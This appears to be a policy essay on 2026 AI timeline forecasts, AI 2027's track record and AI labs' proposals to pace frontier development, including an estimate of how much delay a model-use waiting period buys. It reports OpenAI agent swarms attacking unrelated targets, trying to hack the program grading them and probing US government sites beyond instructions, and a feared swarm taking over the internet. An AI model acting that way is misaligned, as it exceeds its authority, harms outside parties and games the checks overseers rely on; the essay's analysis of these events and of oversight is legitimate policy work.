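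Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems make research so much more efficient that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months, with a fixed pool of compute and no large new source of real-world data. Erdil doesn't rule it out, but thinks the evidence is too weak to make it the main expectation. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate the whole research process, most likely in 2027, and progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he is less sure about the acceleration.

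Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation with it, his figures imply that its chance is nearly 10% a year until the end of 2028 and averages less than 3% a year from then until 2040. He thinks that the next two years are unusually likely to bring it, and that if they don't, it may take a long time. His timeline has shortened since an earlier podcast, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, in which he argued that AI was 30 years or more from transforming the economy. Both men agreed that the gap between 20% and over 50% makes little difference to how seriously governments should prepare.

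Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the main online games store, and that can control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

### Learning from the wider economy

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not necessarily be good at everything else. Tadepalli notes that many people with long timelines expect a bottleneck here, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack data about medicine, management or plumbing. METR's report contains no evidence on the step from AI research to other fields, so the forecasters' high odds for Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 depend on an assumption that their new evidence doesn't test.

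Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them. Faster invention need not speed up the other two. Factories took about four decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Much of the knowledge needed to do a job is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it through use. In risky work such as driving, companies have to gather that experience slowly.

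Narayanan and Kapoor made at least one prediction that outsiders can check. They doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. AI has since matched the best human forecasters on one test, so the prediction still holds, but only narrowly.

In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed in 2027 would not be normal. They therefore still disagree largely about whether strong AGI can arrive that soon. A rapid speed-up inside one lab is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as long as it does not quickly produce AI that can learn other jobs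 without years of practice.

People learn new jobs from far less data than AI needs, and Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find ways of closing that gap. If he is right, AI research can solve the shortage of data from the wider economy. But no lab has yet shown that faster research leads to AI that needs as little data as people do.

Patel offers some evidence that AI researchers can improve data without help from other experts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes a study in which he and a student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Improvements in data explained more of the progress in pretraining than improvements in design did, and they came mostly from better filtering and AI-generated text. However, the study covers only pretraining. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he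 had described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for particular tasks, such as using Excel for financial models. Building these environments takes more knowledge of the outside world.

Patel also discusses the objection that AI research lacks a clear score to improve. He answers that researchers have several, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Text prediction is easy to measure but can mislead, since OpenAI's figures for it did not reflect most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

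### Who changed their minds

Patel changed his mind in 2026. In December 2025 he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term", arguing that if companies were close to an AI that learned as people do, they would not need to train skills into it one by one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

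Patel changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's argument that AI has shown little ability to pose deep new questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a lab mainly wants to know whether a method works, and where trying many combinations of known ideas often succeeds. He still thinks models learn poorly on the job, but he no longer expects this to stop them from automating AI research first.

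One weakness of the analogy is that checking a proof takes little compute, whereas finding out whether an idea improves a frontier model can require a large training run. Mathematics therefore shows what AI can do with fast, reliable feedback, but reveals little about the compute bottleneck. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes a similar difference between software work that is easy to check and other software work. On tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, which surprised the researcher, who had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it was a third to half as long as on METR's tasks.

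The professional forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, also brought their date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

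Some people who revised their forecasts still disagreed with the project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported.

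So many changes in a few weeks are weaker evidence than they seem, because these people read the same METR report, saw the same results in mathematics and often talked to one another. Erdil and Tadepalli had also seen the report and the results.

### The project's record

Forecasters have generally underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

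Like the company leaders, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. That is a good record for a scenario that many people had dismissed as science fiction, although benchmarks and spending are easier to predict than when research will become fully automated.

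Uplift, or AI's effect on research, was the scenario's worst prediction in the February grading, at only 17% of the expected level. Nine months later, METR estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may really have sped up that much, but the forecasters had also changed their evidence, from scattered estimates of how much AI helped programmers to one investigation of a single company. The November dates depend mainly on uplift, which changed more than any other measure between the two gradings.

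## Lab leaders' calls in 2026 for a deliberate slowdown

In 2024 and 2025 the heads of AI labs mostly mentioned a slowdown to deny that one was happening, as Altman did when he wrote that there was no wall. In 2026 they began to propose a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic asked for the option of a pause in June, leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September, and Anthropic and OpenAI each suggested limits at the end of November. So far the labs have done much less than they have proposed. The main new restriction, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for AI research, might delay fully automated research by about two weeks.

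### The option to pause

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research (work on making AI reliably do what its developers intend) could keep up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it, but it did not call for an immediate pause.

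Anthropic thought a pause would mean little unless several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking is the hardest part. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly kept going could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to build the equipment and trust they needed. One lab could pause straight away, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which lab was in front.

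The offer required little of Anthropic because nobody could yet check on other labs in this way. In August, the company was still not slowing its development broadly.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

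### Nine hours in September

OpenAI had already paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of compute gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

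The next day, leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

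Some of the four leaders committed to more than others. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman also expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but promised nothing specific that day. Hassabis had handed leadership of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu the month before.

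### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

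He thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He thought studying the alignment of the models of that time was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment.

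His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside experts get roughly the same access as employees, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. They check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can run into legal trouble.
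- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei considers a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

The first step would make the second easier to enforce, because evaluators inside each company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping to a limit. The evaluators could not detect a secret project in a country that refused to admit them, which was Anthropic's main worry in June.

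### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, by then a former White House official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they regulate. Berkowitz found no similar movement in China.

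Amodei partly accepts the argument about China. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because a longer delay would put Chinese projects ahead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

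The mathematician Olle Häggström also considers the plan too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour but ought to stop.

Others object to who would be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

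### The White House accord

In late September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that some of the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes". But he had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI's dangers.

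On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could meet these oversight deadlines without delaying the training or release of any model. Auditors might still make it easier to check compliance with a future limit on the pace of AI development.

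### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The law would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

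The speed limit is the most specific new idea. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to draw a line somewhere between ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and AI that builds its own successors without human involvement.

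Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In June, Anthropic had expected to pause temporarily if its rivals verifiably did the same. His position is compatible with Anthropic's if he objects only to a long or unilateral pause, but he does not say so.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were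 far beyond their understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

| Proposal | What it limits | When it would take effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research | After each large advance | Deciding which advances count |
| OpenAI's capability limits | How far AI surpasses people | At thresholds not yet set | Measuring capability |
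| Lifland's pause | AI research itself | As soon as possible | Getting China to agree |

OpenAI's proposed limits might not slow anything soon, because if the threshold is high, developers could go as fast as they like until they reach it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the principle, but it is fair until OpenAI names a threshold.

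The choice of measure is a more technical problem. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which it uses to measure text prediction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Pachocki had urged limits based partly on perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, so a developer could use that method to keep making its models more capable under a limit based on perplexity alone. Perplexity also does not show how capable a model is compared with people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

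The companies may struggle to agree on any of this. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has gone over three proposals with his staff, all of which the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard it is to reach an agreement.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days as an experiment, and may lengthen it. It will still use older models for research during that time, so the wait does not simply add 14 days to the development of each new model. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the previous one did, and a lab has to wait *w* days to use it. During the wait, the lab does only as much work as the new model would have allowed in *w*/*s* days. The next model is therefore late by

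*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period slows progress little when each model is only slightly more useful for research than the last, and more when AI is rapidly improving itself. It is therefore well suited to limiting acceleration, but it does not slow progress that comes from more compute or from people's own ideas.

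Häggström supposes that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay that level by at most 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by at most a year to a year and a half.

Lifland estimates smaller delays using the AI Futures Project's model. In the median case, a 60- to 90-day wait beginning in January 2027 delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Even the longer wait would give researchers less than half of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the Superhuman AI Researcher is otherwise due in mid-2027, as some of the project's methods suggest, it would still arrive that year.

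These estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. Anthropic's own rule applies to each model that advances the frontier, but whether a model does so can also be hard to judge when successive models score as close together as Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did.

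### What has slowed since September

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Security is a better reason for the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

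Companies have kept releasing models quickly:

- Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.
- OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than eight weeks after it paused training for the second time.
- Google released four Gemini 4 models in a little over five weeks.
- Musk predicted in November that xAI's Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, as International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

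Releases lag behind research, so the models released in the autumn mostly reflect work companies did before they endorsed a slower pace. If Anthropic is really slowing down, the first signs should appear in its 2027 releases.

Spending has not visibly slowed either, since the companies that invest most in data centres planned to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. But spending is a poor test of a deliberate slowdown, because companies ordered most of this data-centre capacity before September and can use it to serve customers. The compute each lab uses for AI research would be a much better test, but no lab publishes that figure regularly.

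### The forecast behind the calls

All these calls are based on a forecast that AI will speed up its own development. Amodei wrote in September that AI had already sped it up drastically. This went further than his company's August risk report, and in October Google DeepMind found no such speed-up in its own research. METR's estimate for Anthropic supported his claim better, but it came out two months after his essay.

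His case for caution doesn't depend entirely on acceleration. If progress had doubled in speed and a dangerous swarm was 6 to 12 months away, it would be 12 to 24 months away at the old speed. Developers would still have to prepare for it, though they would have more time.

A lab leader who forecasts very powerful AI can warn the public, attract investors and ask for restraint without contradiction, because such AI could be both enormously valuable and very dangerous. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and fears that it could soon take over the internet. Karpf notes that Anthropic told investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Altman similarly endorsed a slower pace six days after OpenAI reported strong progress towards a fully automated researcher. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) joked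 that it was a pity nobody could do something about it.

A "slowdown" can also be smaller than it sounds. Amodei wants to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and says progress will still seem fast. If AI had doubled the pace of progress and companies then slowed down by a quarter, models would still improve 1.5 times as fast as they did before the doubling. A graph covering several years would show an acceleration despite the deliberate slowdown.

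### The charge of commercial interest

Critics suspect that the calls serve the companies' own interests, partly because a warning that a company's product may soon improve itself also advertises the product. Another reason is the timing of Anthropic's share sale. Days before the June essay, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, as Fudan University points out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It was still preparing the sale when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and it went public in November.

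Anthropic could also gain from a slowdown that applied to everyone. Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a leader benefits if its rivals have less chance to catch up. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of their motives.

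The charge of regulatory capture is weaker, at least against Amodei's proposed law. Big companies can more easily afford audits and evaluators than small ones can, but the law's requirements apply mainly to frontier companies. A company seeking protection would also normally want one federal law to replace stricter state laws and limit its liability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes both. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

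Berkowitz suggests a different motive, that a voluntary slowdown might help the industry avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. The September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. That motive would explain why so many rivals agreed at once, but not why OpenAI had already paused training in July.

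Some of the companies' decisions involved real sacrifices. OpenAI twice stopped training, and Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic has delayed its next model despite pressure from investors, but its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. He could reasonably fear falling behind if Anthropic alone waited longer, though this is the competitive pressure he wants the industry to resist. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic adds to that pressure by racing to stay ahead. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks it also gives Anthropic more influence over how careful other companies are.

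A lab gives better evidence of its sincerity when it grants outsiders access, because they may find something embarrassing. METR was able to report that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and investors might welcome METR's finding of faster progress.

Forecasters with no AI product to promote, such as the AI Futures Project and Sentinel, have made similar predictions, though they rely partly on evidence from Anthropic. Neither Lifland nor Häggström thinks the companies are asking for too much, and both want the companies to stop rather than slow down.
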